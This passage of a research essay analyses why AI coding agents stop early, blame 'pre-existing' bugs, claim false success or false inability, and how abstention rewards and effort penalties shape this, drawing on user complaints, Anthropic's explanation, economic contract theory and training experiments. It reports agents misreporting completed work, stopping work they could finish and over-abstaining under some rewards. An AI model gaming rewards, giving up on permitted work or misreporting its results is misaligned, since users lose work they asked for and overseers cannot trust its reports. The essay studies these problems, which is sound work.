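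Like Advani's text patterns, the hook can't tell whether a statement is true. It would be triggered by "I fixed the known issue" and by a correct report that a test had failed before the agent touched the code. In the second case, it would reply that nothing is pre-existing and that the agent's own work caused the failure. It would also tell an agent not to ask "Shall I proceed?" before deleting a database. Users disagree about how often such messages are honest. In the discussion under a post by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who posts as bcherny, one developer wrote that a "pre-existing issue" is never pre-existing, while another had seen Claude identify several correctly. If the hook were used as a training penalty, it would penalize honest admissions along with excuses.

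Other users were divided in the same way. In *Issue*, a Hacker News thread about the audit, many described the same decline, and one said Claude had told him to go to bed. Several who gave the agent small, well-specified tasks had noticed no decline. One sceptic suggested that dozens of agents adding over 100,000 lines of code in a weekend might have produced a codebase that no model could maintain. The audit can't rule this out, because it doesn't compare the same tasks before and after the reported decline.

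### Anthropic's explanation

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on April 23, 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the company's products.

| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Less thinking, in exchange for shorter waits |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour |
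| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in the final reply | April 16 to 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the models were not to blame. Anthropic made a slightly narrower claim, that its API, which other software uses to reach the models, was not affected. Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problem at first. Before lowering the default effort, the company had measured only slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter delays on most tasks.

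The dates of the changes only partly match the audit. The hook's counts end on March 25, the day before the second change, so only the lower default effort could have contributed to them. None of the three changes can explain the decline in February, because files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, from 6.3 two weeks earlier. In his reply to the audit, Cherny mentioned another possible cause, a February 9 change that let the model decide how long to think, but Anthropic's later list omits it. One Hacker News user reported that turning this feature off and raising the effort restored the old performance, but the audit's author said he had done both and still had the problem.

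Some complaints came from outside Claude Code. A Hacker News user saw the same habits in Opus 4.6, the model Claude Code used at the time, when running it through Microsoft's Copilot. In *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, on the forum of another programming tool, Cursor, Peter_Jaeger wrote that agents mostly completed only about 20% of what he had described. These are anecdotes, but changes inside Claude Code can't explain them. InfoQ (2026) reports a further objection, raised on Reddit, that Anthropic didn't address Claude Code's practice of passing some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model.

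Even if the lower effort setting caused all of the March decline, that would explain why the behaviour became more common, but not why a model that thinks less should propose a stopping point or blame an old bug instead of just making more mistakes. The model probably already had those tendencies from training.

### Later models stop early, and also late

The complaints continued after Anthropic reversed the changes. Anthropic's internal pilot users of Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, repeatedly reported that it stopped early and hesitated too much. It asked unnecessary follow-up questions and, like its predecessor, sometimes told people to go to bed. In a personal blog post, *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, rentierdigital describes subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a job) that read a few files and then reported that they had been instructed not to change the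 code. The blogger blames three sentences that Claude Code adds to every file it reads. If the subagents misread those sentences, this is a case of false inability caused by an honest misunderstanding.

Controlled tests show why agents stop more clearly than user complaints do. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents had to keep building on their own code through a series of steps, each with a time budget. They stopped because they judged the work complete, often wrongly, and not because they had run out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and for the same model and step, passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, and in many failures they had seen evidence of the defect and explained it away.

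In their final reports, two Claude models disclosed gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while the other models did so in at most 37%. But the Claude models also stopped with time left. They were more honest about unfinished work but no more persistent, so a grader that rewarded only disclosure would have rewarded them for stopping when they did.

Agents often keep working after they have solved a task. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured when an agent first produced a correct patch, across three benchmarks and five models. In its main settings, a median of 35–60% of the steps in a solved run came after that point. The agents spent most of these extra steps checking and exploring, and sometimes broke the fix. Laziness is a poor description of a system that stops too early on some tasks and too late on others. A simpler explanation is that agents are bad at judging whether their work is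 correct.

### Proposed causes of early stopping

Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, blames two opposing pressures in training. He told Nolan that human graders preferred long answers because they looked thorough, so models learned to write more. Long answers cost more to produce, and developers then pushed models to be concise. When they push too far, he says, models do less than the user asked. The preference for long answers could also encourage false success, since a grader who rewards answers for looking thorough may reward a long report on work the model didn't do.

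Singhal's account is plausible, but he offers no experiment. Anthropic did test an instruction to be brief, by removing lines from its prompt one at a time, and found the 3% drop. That test measured coding quality, not early stopping. Nolan also links the brevity instruction to the findings of Laurenzo's audit, but that can't be right, because Anthropic added the instruction two weeks after the audit's data end.

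Another possible cause is the need to save computing power. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that developers train models to solve problems without using too much computing power, and that this goal can conflict with what the user asked for. Lowering the default effort is a direct example. Some users accused Anthropic of cutting quality because it was short of computing capacity. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company denied this. The audit offers little support for the users' theory. If heavy load were the cause, thinking should have been deeper outside working hours, but after March 8 its estimated median depth was 17.7% lower during those hours.

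Models may also stop because they misjudge how much space is left in their context window. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it believed its window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition calls this context anxiety, and Anthropic saw it too. Summarising the earlier conversation didn't fix it, so Anthropic's developers cleared the window completely and gave a fresh agent a written handoff. When an agent says it must stop for this reason, it is reporting a false belief. A reward for honesty wouldn't correct that belief, but an accurate count of the remaining space might.

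*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* suggests that training data may explain why agents patch code instead of redesigning it. Programmers often work to tight deadlines and ship small fixes, so a model that learns from their work may learn to do the same.

### Is a reward for abstaining to blame?

None of these sources links a deployed model's laziness to a reward for abstaining. Neither Anthropic nor the researchers Nolan interviewed mention such a reward. The link remains possible, since developers publish few details of their training rewards, but the complaints can't establish it. Laurenzo's audit can't test it even indirectly, because the hook had no pattern for "I cannot" or "unable to", the words such a reward would most directly encourage.

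The complaints do show that users notice early stopping and that it is expensive. According to Fortune (2026), several heavy users of Claude Code said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic gave up the shorter waits it had gained from medium effort and reset usage limits for all subscribers. A developer who tests a reward for admissions therefore has good reason to include tasks that the model can finish. The developer also has good reason to account for the time and tokens the work takes, because pressure to save either can encourage stopping even when an admission earns nothing.

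## What should an admission be worth when trying takes effort?

Chow's rule treats the chance of success as fixed. That suits an image classifier, which already has the image it must label. An agent that has to repair a program can raise its chance of success by working, but the work uses time and tokens. If the reward is reduced for using them, the agent may score best by admitting it cannot do the task before it tries.

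### Two limits on the credit

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. An agent can decline a task at once, or make an honest attempt that lowers its score by c points and succeeds with probability p. It knows whether the attempt worked. If the attempt failed, the agent can admit this or claim success anyway. A correct result scores 1 and an admission scores a. A false claim scores −λ if the grader catches it and 1 if the grader misses it, which happens with probability u.

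Declining at once earns a. Trying, and admitting any failure, earns on average

p + (1 − p)a − c.

This is more than a when p(1 − a) > c, which gives an upper limit on the credit:

a < 1 − c/p.

After a failed attempt, a false claim earns u − (1 − u)λ on average. The agent does better by admitting the failure if

a > u − (1 − u)λ.

The agent declines work it might have done if the credit is above the upper limit, and claims success after failing if the credit is below the lower limit. The table shows both limits for an effort cost of 0.1.

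| Success chance p | Chance u that a false claim passes | Error penalty λ | Credit must exceed | Credit must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 (no value works) |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.17 (no value works) |
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

When no credit value works, the agent skips the task at every value. In the second row, with a credit below 0.3, the agent does best by claiming success without working, which earns 0.3. Working first and lying only after a failure earns 0.27. With a credit above 0.3, the agent declines at once.

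A penalty of 1 makes a workable credit possible again, and so can a grader that catches more false claims, as the last row shows. In general, a workable credit exists when c/p is less than (1 − u)(1 + λ). With the first row's values of c and u, the chance of success must be above 14% with no penalty, or above 7% with a penalty of 1.

An admission therefore needs little credit. Once λ exceeds u/(1 − u), which is 0.43 when u is 0.3, a credit of zero is enough to make honesty the better choice. With zero credit, the agent also tries exactly when p is greater than c, meaning the expected reward from trying exceeds the effort. A higher credit makes it give up on some of these tasks. When c is 0.1, the agent tries only if its chance of success is above 20% for a credit of 0.5, or above 40% for a credit of 0.75. A developer could instead vary the credit with the difficulty of the task.

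The penalty helps because it makes the deduction for effort smaller relative to the gap between the scores for a success and a caught false claim. If we rescale the scores so that a caught false claim earns 0 and a success earns 1, the deduction becomes c/(1 + λ) and the lower limit on the credit becomes u. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 is therefore the same as halving the deduction and adjusting the credit to match. A developer who doesn't want negative scores can reduce the deduction directly.

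The assumption that the agent knows whether it succeeded is strong. The coding agents in *Multi-step SWE* often judged their work complete when it wasn't. Suppose an agent mistakes 30% of its failures for successes, and the grader misses these mistakes as often as it misses lies. With a penalty of 1 and zero credit for an admission, trying is worthwhile for this agent only if its chance of success is at least about 20%, compared with 10% for an agent that always knows whether it succeeded. A heavy penalty therefore discourages such an agent from attempting the task, as well as from lying.

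The model also assumes that the agent maximises its expected score minus the effort it spends, and that it can estimate its chance of success before it starts. GPT-5 mini's answers under extreme scoring rules showed that it wasn't maximising its expected score, so the two limits are best read as showing which behaviour a reward favours on average.

### Where the cost of effort comes from

During training, effort counts against a language model only if the developer builds a penalty for it into the reward or the setting. Developers usually add a length penalty, because reasoning models often write far more than a problem needs. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a standard version in which a correct answer of length l scores 1 − γl, where γ is a small constant, and a wrong answer scores 0 at any length.

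This version penalizes only correct answers, which changes the upper limit on the credit for an admission, a. If c is the penalty on a correct answer, trying earns p(1 − c) + (1 − p)a, which is more than a whenever a < 1 − c. This limit does not depend on p, the chance of success. With a penalty of 0.1, the credit can be as high as 0.9 before declining becomes the better choice, even on a task the agent would complete only one time in ten. So whether a length penalty leads a model to give up on hard tasks depends largely on whether the penalty also applies to failed attempts.

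*Learning When to Stop* (2025), a study of models that reason in internal states instead of written text, applies its length penalty only to correct answers for a similar reason, to avoid discouraging effort on harder inputs. The penalty compares each correct answer's length with the others in the group and averages zero, so a group can raise its total reward only by becoming more accurate. Even so, the penalty by itself could lead the model to shorten its reasoning and become less accurate.

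The illustrative model leaves out this problem because it treats effort as all or nothing. A real agent can work a little less and accept a slightly lower chance of success. A credit for admissions strengthens the incentive to do so, because it reduces what the agent gains by succeeding. A length penalty of 0.1 equals 10% of that gain when admissions earn no credit, but 40% when they earn 0.75, because success is then worth only 0.25 more than an admission.

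How much a model can safely shorten its answers depends on the model and the problem. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model could cut its reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 90% and still answer correctly. But according to the same paper, accuracy collapses once a penalty pushes answers below the length the model needs. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, lists several safeguards. For example, Light-R1 limits the reward for shortening correct answers so that lengths don't collapse early in training, and a method by Su and Cardie adjusts the penalty to the model's accuracy during training.

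Other schemes also penalize the length of failed attempts. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the penalty begins only when a response nears the maximum length, and then rises linearly. Correct answers to hard problems receive a smaller penalty, wrong answers receive a fixed fraction of the penalty, and responses cut off at the maximum receive all of it. The scheme has no separate score for admissions. If a developer treated them as wrong answers, an agent that worked almost to the limit before admitting failure would score lower than one that gave up in its first line.

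*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) goes further and gives −1 to any response that exceeds the maximum length, a lower score than a wrong answer gets. It adds this penalty because, in preliminary experiments, about 10% of responses were abnormally long due to the model repeating itself. But if admissions and other failures scored 0 under this rule, an agent would score higher on average by declining any task on which it was more likely to exceed the limit than to succeed.

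A time or step limit on a single task doesn't affect the agent's score until the agent reaches it. If running out of time scores the same as any other failure, the agent has no reason to stop early except to leave enough time to write an honest report. When several tasks share one budget, using a step on one task means giving up the reward it could have earned on another. Admitting that it can't do a task can then be the right decision if this frees up steps for an easier one.

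If the reward has no penalty for effort and no shared budget, c is zero, and trying is the better choice at any credit below 1. A developer who sees a model giving up can therefore check the effort penalty before concluding that the credit is too high.

### Paying workers to report bad news

Economists have studied the same conflict inside firms. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, modelled an employer who can't observe how hard a worker tries. The worker chooses high or low effort and then privately learns x, the probability that the project will succeed. High effort makes large values of x more likely. The worker reports x, and the employer can cancel the project before the outcome is known. Both care only about average earnings, and the worker's pay can't fall below a fixed minimum.

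If the employer can't cancel the project, it can get honest reports without paying extra for them. The best contract bases pay on the outcome alone, so the worker loses nothing by telling the truth. The employer can still act on a warning, for instance by licensing another firm's technology as a backup. As long as the project runs to its end, the employer sees the outcome and can use it to reward effort.

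Something similar is possible in training if the grader asks for a best guess after every abstention, as Zong and colleagues did in their tests. But Levitt and Snyder's contract leaves the worker indifferent between honesty and silence. Likewise, a score that depended only on the final answer would give the model no reason to abstain.

Cancellation changes the result because nobody finds out how a cancelled project would have ended. The employer loses evidence about the worker's effort and must pay more for success to make up for it. The best contract pays the minimum wage for a failure the worker didn't warn about, the highest wage for success and something in between for a warning that leads to cancellation. Let z be the cutoff, the success chance below which the employer cancels, and k the extra cost to the worker of high effort. The bonuses above the minimum wage are

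success bonus = k / (E_high[max(x, z)] − E_low[max(x, z)]),

warning bonus = z × success bonus.

E_high and E_low are averages under high and low effort. The formula contains max(x, z) because a worker who continues receives x times the success bonus on average, while one who reports bad news receives z times that bonus for certain. If the success bonus is set to 1, the warning bonus is the abstention credit and equals the answer threshold, as in the three-way reward with no error penalty.

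An example shows how much the cutoff matters. Suppose success earns the employer 60, failure costs 60, high effort costs the worker 1 more than low effort, and the minimum wage is zero. With low effort, x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With high effort, its density is 2x, so it averages two thirds. When the employer pays for high effort, the formulas give these results.

| Cancellation rule | Success bonus | Warning bonus | Average pay | Employer's average profit |
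|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancel | 6 | – | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Cancel below 0.36 (best cutoff) | 8.5 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 18.2 |
| Cancel below 0.5 (break-even) | 12 | 6 | 8.5 | 16.5 |

If the employer paid no bonuses and accepted low effort, profit would be 15. Projects with a success chance below 0.5 lose money on average, but cancelling all of them doubles the success bonus the employer must offer. The employer does better by letting some of these projects run and paying about 36% of the success bonus for a warning, instead of 50%. Levitt and Snyder prove that, in general, an employer who wants high effort should always continue some projects that look unprofitable.

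This requires the employer to keep a promise not to cancel. Without that promise, the worker knows the employer will cancel every losing project. Warnings can then weaken the incentive to work so much that the employer does better without them. A training script doesn't have this problem, because it applies the published scores whatever the model reports.

Reward points, unlike wages, also cost nothing. A developer can give a false claim any negative score because a model can't resign, whereas an employer can't push pay below the minimum. Training therefore avoids much of the expense of obtaining warnings, as in the first table, where a penalty of 1 reopened the range. The lost evidence remains a problem, because when an agent declines and the attempt ends there, the grader can't tell an honest admission from a false claim of inability.

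The paper suggests that the employer let a few randomly chosen projects continue after bad news and pay a very large bonus if they succeed. As the share of projects continued this way shrinks and the bonus grows, the result comes as close as desired to what an employer who could observe effort would achieve. A developer could likewise make the agent continue after some of its admissions and give it a large reward if it succeeds. But a rare reward gives the training software few examples to learn from, and an agent that continues with little effort may fail and appear to confirm that it couldn't do the task.

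Levitt and Snyder also note that employers can monitor workers instead of paying them for warnings where monitoring is cheap, as with a bank teller, but that this is harder in research and development. A developer can record every tool call an agent makes, which is far more than most employers see of their workers' actions. Those records show whether the agent tried something, but not always whether it tried sensibly.

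### Bad news that takes work to find

*When and How to Reward Bad News* (Kuvalekar and Ravi, 2018) studies a worker who has to look for bad news. The worker divides time between seeking proof that a project will succeed and seeking proof that it will fail, as a mathematician might look for either a proof or a counterexample. The employer pays for the work and can fire the worker at any moment. The best contract either pays nothing for bad news or pays as much for it as for good news.

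In some cases, the employer should reward bad news only if the project looks promising at the start. Bad news is then unlikely, so offering to pay for it costs little. If the project looks poor from the start, the employer would have to pay too often.

In the illustrative model, giving an admission the same credit as a success, 1, would make an agent decline every task that took any effort. Equal credit is safe in Kuvalekar and Ravi's model because the worker has to search to find bad news, and that news is conclusive evidence that both sides can see. A footnote mentions that a worker might fabricate bad news or sabotage the project, but the analysis leaves out both possibilities. The result therefore supports generous credit for an agent that can prove a task impossible, for instance by showing that two requirements contradict each other, but not the same credit for an agent that only says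 "I cannot do this".

### Tolerating early failure

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asked how to pay someone to try a new method that will probably fail at first. The model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the worker can shirk, use a familiar method with a known success chance p₁, or try a new method with an unknown success chance p₂. The new method looks worse than the familiar one at the start, but one success would make it look better. Exploration means trying the new method first, then keeping it if it works and returning to the familiar one if it fails.

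Paying for success in the first period would encourage the worker to play it safe. The best contract for exploration therefore pays instead for two successes in a row or for a success that follows a failure. It never pays for failure in the second period, since that would only encourage shirking.

Payment for failure in the first period makes sense under narrow conditions. The new method must cost the worker enough, compared with the familiar one, that the worker would otherwise choose the familiar one. Exploration must also be radical, which Manso defines as

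(1 − E[p₂]) / (1 − p₁) ≥ E[p₂] × E[p₂ | success] / p₁².

The left side measures how strongly an early failure suggests that the worker explored, and the right side measures how strongly two successes suggest it. Suppose the familiar method works half the time. If the new method has an expected 0.3 chance of success, rising to 0.7 after one success, the left side is 1.4 and the right side is 0.84, so exploration is radical and early failure is the better evidence of it. If those chances are 0.45 and 0.8, the left side is 1.1 and the right side is 1.44, so the employer should reward two successes instead.

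Even when exploration is radical, paying for failure isn't enough, because the easiest way to fail is to shirk. The contract also needs a large reward for later success, so that a worker who fails on purpose loses the chance to earn it. Manso finds that a series of short-term contracts can't reproduce the best long-term contract for exploration, and for some costs can't produce exploration at all. The paper cites a laboratory experiment in which combining tolerance for early failure with rewards for long-term success encouraged innovation.

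For an AI agent, the result supports scoring the whole attempt. An agent that tries an unusual repair, reports that it failed and then completes the task another way should not be penalised for the failed step. A separate bonus for every reported failure would let the agent collect points by failing repeatedly. However, Manso's employer observes every success and failure directly, which an AI agent's trainer may not, so the contract doesn't need to reward honest reporting. The finding that final failure should earn nothing therefore leaves open whether an honest report of failure should earn more than a false claim of success.

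### Scoring rules that reward finding out

In the models so far, rewards depend on outcomes and warnings. A grader can also ask for a probability and apply a proper scoring rule, under which an AI gets the highest expected score by reporting its true belief. The quadratic rule, for example, gives a score of 1 − (θ − r)², where r is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. But a proper rule may give an honest report of ignorance almost as high a score as an informed one.

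*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) looks for the proper scoring rule, with scores between 0 and 1, that maximises the difference between a forecaster's expected score with effort and without it. The best rule for a single question is V-shaped. The expected score is lowest when the forecaster reports the belief they held before doing any work, and it rises in a straight line as the reported belief moves away from that point in either direction.

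For a yes-or-no question with even odds, the V-shaped rule is equivalent to an exam that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Suppose that studying the question moves the forecaster's probability of "yes" from 50% to either 40% or 60%. Studying then raises the expected score by 0.1 under the V-shaped rule but only by 0.01 under the quadratic rule. If the effort of studying is equivalent to losing 0.05 points, studying is worthwhile only under the V-shaped rule.

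The problem came from a classroom, where the quadratic rule had failed to make students put enough effort into grading each other's work. A drawback of the V-shaped rule is that the designer has to know the average belief before effort in order to place the rule's lowest point. Li and colleagues show that when the designer doesn't know this average, the quadratic rule's worst-case performance is within a constant factor of the best available. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds settings in which the quadratic and logarithmic rules are optimal.

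Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, state how large the scores must be. A student faces a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Studying takes effort worth c points, and it reveals the answer with probability p and otherwise reveals nothing. Of the rules that make studying worthwhile, the one with the lowest maximum score gives 2c/p points for a correct answer, c/p for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

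With p at 0.5 and c at 0.1, those payments are 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A student who doesn't study earns 0.2 by admitting ignorance and averages 0.2 by guessing. One who studies earns 0.3 on average, minus 0.1 for the effort, which also leaves 0.2. If we divide these amounts by 0.4, the credit is 0.5 and the effort is 0.25. A guess passes half the time, so u is 0.5, and both limits on the credit are 0.5. The two limits meet at the lowest maximum payment that leaves any workable credit.

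Hartline and colleagues propose two families of rules for scoring several questions at once. One adds up the scores for the separate questions and limits the total to a set range. The other sets a target number of correct answers. In its simplest form, with a target of one, a student gets full marks for at least one correct answer and no wrong ones, nothing if any answer is wrong, and half marks for answering none. This form suits questions on which even hard work seldom reveals the answer. Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of the two families always achieves at least 1/1091 of the best possible result, but this bound is so low that it gives little indication of how well the rules would work in practice.

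A student's effort changes what the student knows about the question but not the correct answer, whereas an agent that forecasts its own success can affect the result. Under the quadratic rule, it could state a 0% chance of success, do nothing and receive the maximum score for an accurate forecast. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) cites a 2012 model by Bacon and colleagues that is closer to this situation, in which an agent predicts when it will finish its own task and also decides how hard to work. An AI agent rewarded for its forecasts also needs a separate reward for completing the task, large enough that it doesn't gain by failing on purpose.

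All of these economic models assume that the agent understands the payments and chooses the best plan. An AI model in training doesn't choose a plan in this way, and its chance of success changes as it practises. If it rarely succeeds at a task early in training, declining may score better than trying, even though practice would have raised its chance of success enough to make trying worthwhile.

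## Why can a model trained on a fixed abstention reward stop answering?

The simplest training schemes fix the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in advance and apply them to every question until training ends, even though the model's chance of success changes as it trains. Some of these schemes have produced models that abstain selectively, while others with only slightly different scores have produced models that hardly answer at all.

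### Selective abstention with a penalty of 1

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. They used GRPO and the three-way reward with a penalty of 1. For comparison, they trained both models with a right-or-wrong reward that gave −1 for both abstentions and errors, and trained Llama with two other values of the abstention credit. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG with the web pages.

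| Training | Answer threshold | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way, credit −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three-way, credit 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three-way, credit 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

With a credit of 0, the model trained on the three-way reward gave half as many wrong answers as the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward, and only 3.7 points fewer correct ones. If the two models were otherwise equally capable, about one in six of the answers it withheld would have been right, far below the 50% threshold. Raising the credit to 0.5 made the model withhold about ten more answers per hundred questions, and about six of those would have been right. That is a poor tradeoff for most users, but it is consistent with a threshold of 75%.

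The model also abstained on the right questions. On a set of difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time and got the rest wrong, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly the whole set incorrectly. The training didn't make it abstain too often on other subjects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%.

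Training on worked examples did much worse on that test than training with a reward. Using a method called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and taught the model to reply "I don't know" if none was right. The resulting model abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems, although the original model solved 83% of them. Training on worked examples can therefore cause over-abstention too.

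But the same three-way reward failed when Wei and colleagues replaced the grader, a language model, with a simple set of rules. Wrong answers fell to 3.6% and the average score was −3.6 points per hundred questions, so the model got almost nothing right and abstained about 96% of the time. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the language model's finer judgement of partly correct answers. The model probably learned to abstain because the strict rules rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. If a model is right 60% of the time but the grader rejects a third of its correct answers, an answer earns the point only 40% of the time, and abstaining scores better.

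### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the error penalty instead of the credit. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the usual three-way reward with Dr. GRPO, the GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained a separate Qwen3.5-4B model for each value of λ on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

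| Error penalty λ | Answer threshold | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors but also lost one correct answer per hundred problems. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on about 34 more problems per hundred than the model with no penalty, and roughly 26 of those withheld answers would have been right. That is about 75%, which is below the 91% threshold, so abstaining was consistent with the penalty, although a user would probably call it over-abstention.

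The penalty had stronger effects in a second experiment, which trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles. In these logic puzzles, the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. The share of the model's answers that were correct rose from 84% with no penalty to 95% at λ = 1, 97% at λ = 2 and over 99% at λ = 10. In most cases, the models trained with penalties of 1 to 10 abstained on 5–15% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones.

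At λ = 10, however, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 steps, and this didn't fall to 10% until step 300. At λ = 20 it ended up abstaining on everything. This may be because a model that answered every puzzle would have lost points at both penalties. The model trained without a penalty got 83.7% of the puzzles right and about 16% wrong, which would earn an average of +0.04 points per puzzle at a penalty of 5, −0.76 at 10 and −2.36 at 20. These figures are only a rough guide, because a model's accuracy at the start of training also matters, and it was probably lower.

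The format rules may have further encouraged the model to abstain, because a short "I don't know" avoided the risk of exceeding the length limit. A response with missing tags or more than 4,096 tokens received half the penalty for a wrong answer, so at λ = 20 a long attempt that ran out of space lost 10 points.

Some of the learned abstention was unnecessary. When the λ = 1 model abstained on a puzzle, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again, up to 64 times. Its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and its correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. About four in five of the added answers were therefore right, although the model should have abstained only when its chance of being right was below one in two. The comparison slightly favors answering, since the model may have replied only on the attempts where its reasoning went well.

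Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model for all penalties, drawing λ at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stating it in the prompt. On the MATH problems, this model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points for the separate models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better overall. Mohamadi and colleagues suspect that the changing penalties acted partly as noise in the reward during training.

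### The same credit, two different outcomes

A reward scheme that works for one model can make another stop answering. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

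| Abstention credit | Answer threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

The models' accuracy before training accounts for much of the difference. Without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right. That is between the thresholds for credits of −0.25 and 0, and its abstentions jumped from 7% at the first credit to 78% at the second. Qwen got 67.5% right, which is above every threshold in the table, and it answered most questions at every credit. At a credit of −0.5 neither model abstained, as expected, because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

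Granite answered no questions at a credit of 0.3, which was more abstention than the rule required. At a credit of 0, it had answered about 21% of the questions and got about 71% of those right, so it should have kept answering them at a threshold of 65%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the 71% figure is based on about 21 answers. The jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be due to chance.

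On the MATH problems, the model's initial tendency to abstain mattered more than the credit for abstaining. Granite abstained on only 0.03% of these problems before training, so GRPO's groups of eight rollouts almost never contained an abstention to reinforce. With a credit of −0.25, the trained model never abstained, and its accuracy rose from about 50% to 66%. Jha and colleagues then repeated the training on a model that had first been taught to abstain with a version of R-Tuning. This model got little practice at solving problems. With the same credit, it abstained on 81.2% of them and solved 8.6%. With a credit of 0, it abstained on 96.1%.

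The same preliminary step had the opposite effect on the medical questions. With a credit of 0, the model abstained on 7% of them after the step, compared with 78% without it. Jha and colleagues don't explain this difference, but it suggests that the credit alone can't reliably predict a model's behaviour.

### How answering dies out

Che and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of how a model can go from selective abstention to near-total silence. They treat abstaining as an action that the model samples, in the same way that it samples a word. Let P be the model's chance of answering a given question. The model sets P through an internal number v,

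P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)),

so a large positive v means that it almost always answers and a large negative v that it almost never does. Let m be the expected score of an answer, which is (1 + λ)p − λ as before. The expected score of the model's choice is then P × m, and raising v slightly changes it at the rate

P(1 − P) × m.

Training moves v in proportion to this rate. The KL penalty pulls v back towards its original value v₀ at the rate

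β × P(1 − P) × (v₀ − v),

where β is the penalty's coefficient. Both expressions contain the factor P(1 − P), which approaches zero as answering becomes rare.

Suppose β is 0.01 and λ is 4.5, which makes the answer threshold 82%. The model starts by answering 88% of the time. A hard question, which it would get right 25% of the time, pushes v down, and an easy one, which it would get right 95% of the time, pushes v up.

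| Chance of answering P | Push from a hard question | Push from an easy question | KL pull towards answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | −0.33 | +0.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.78 | +0.18 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | −0.031 | +0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 0.0001 | −0.0003 | +0.00007 | 0.00001 |

By the last row, all three have almost vanished. When a model answers once in ten thousand attempts, training hardly ever samples an answer and the reward it earns. The KL pull fades because the divergence is averaged over the model's current outputs, and only a tiny share of those are answers.

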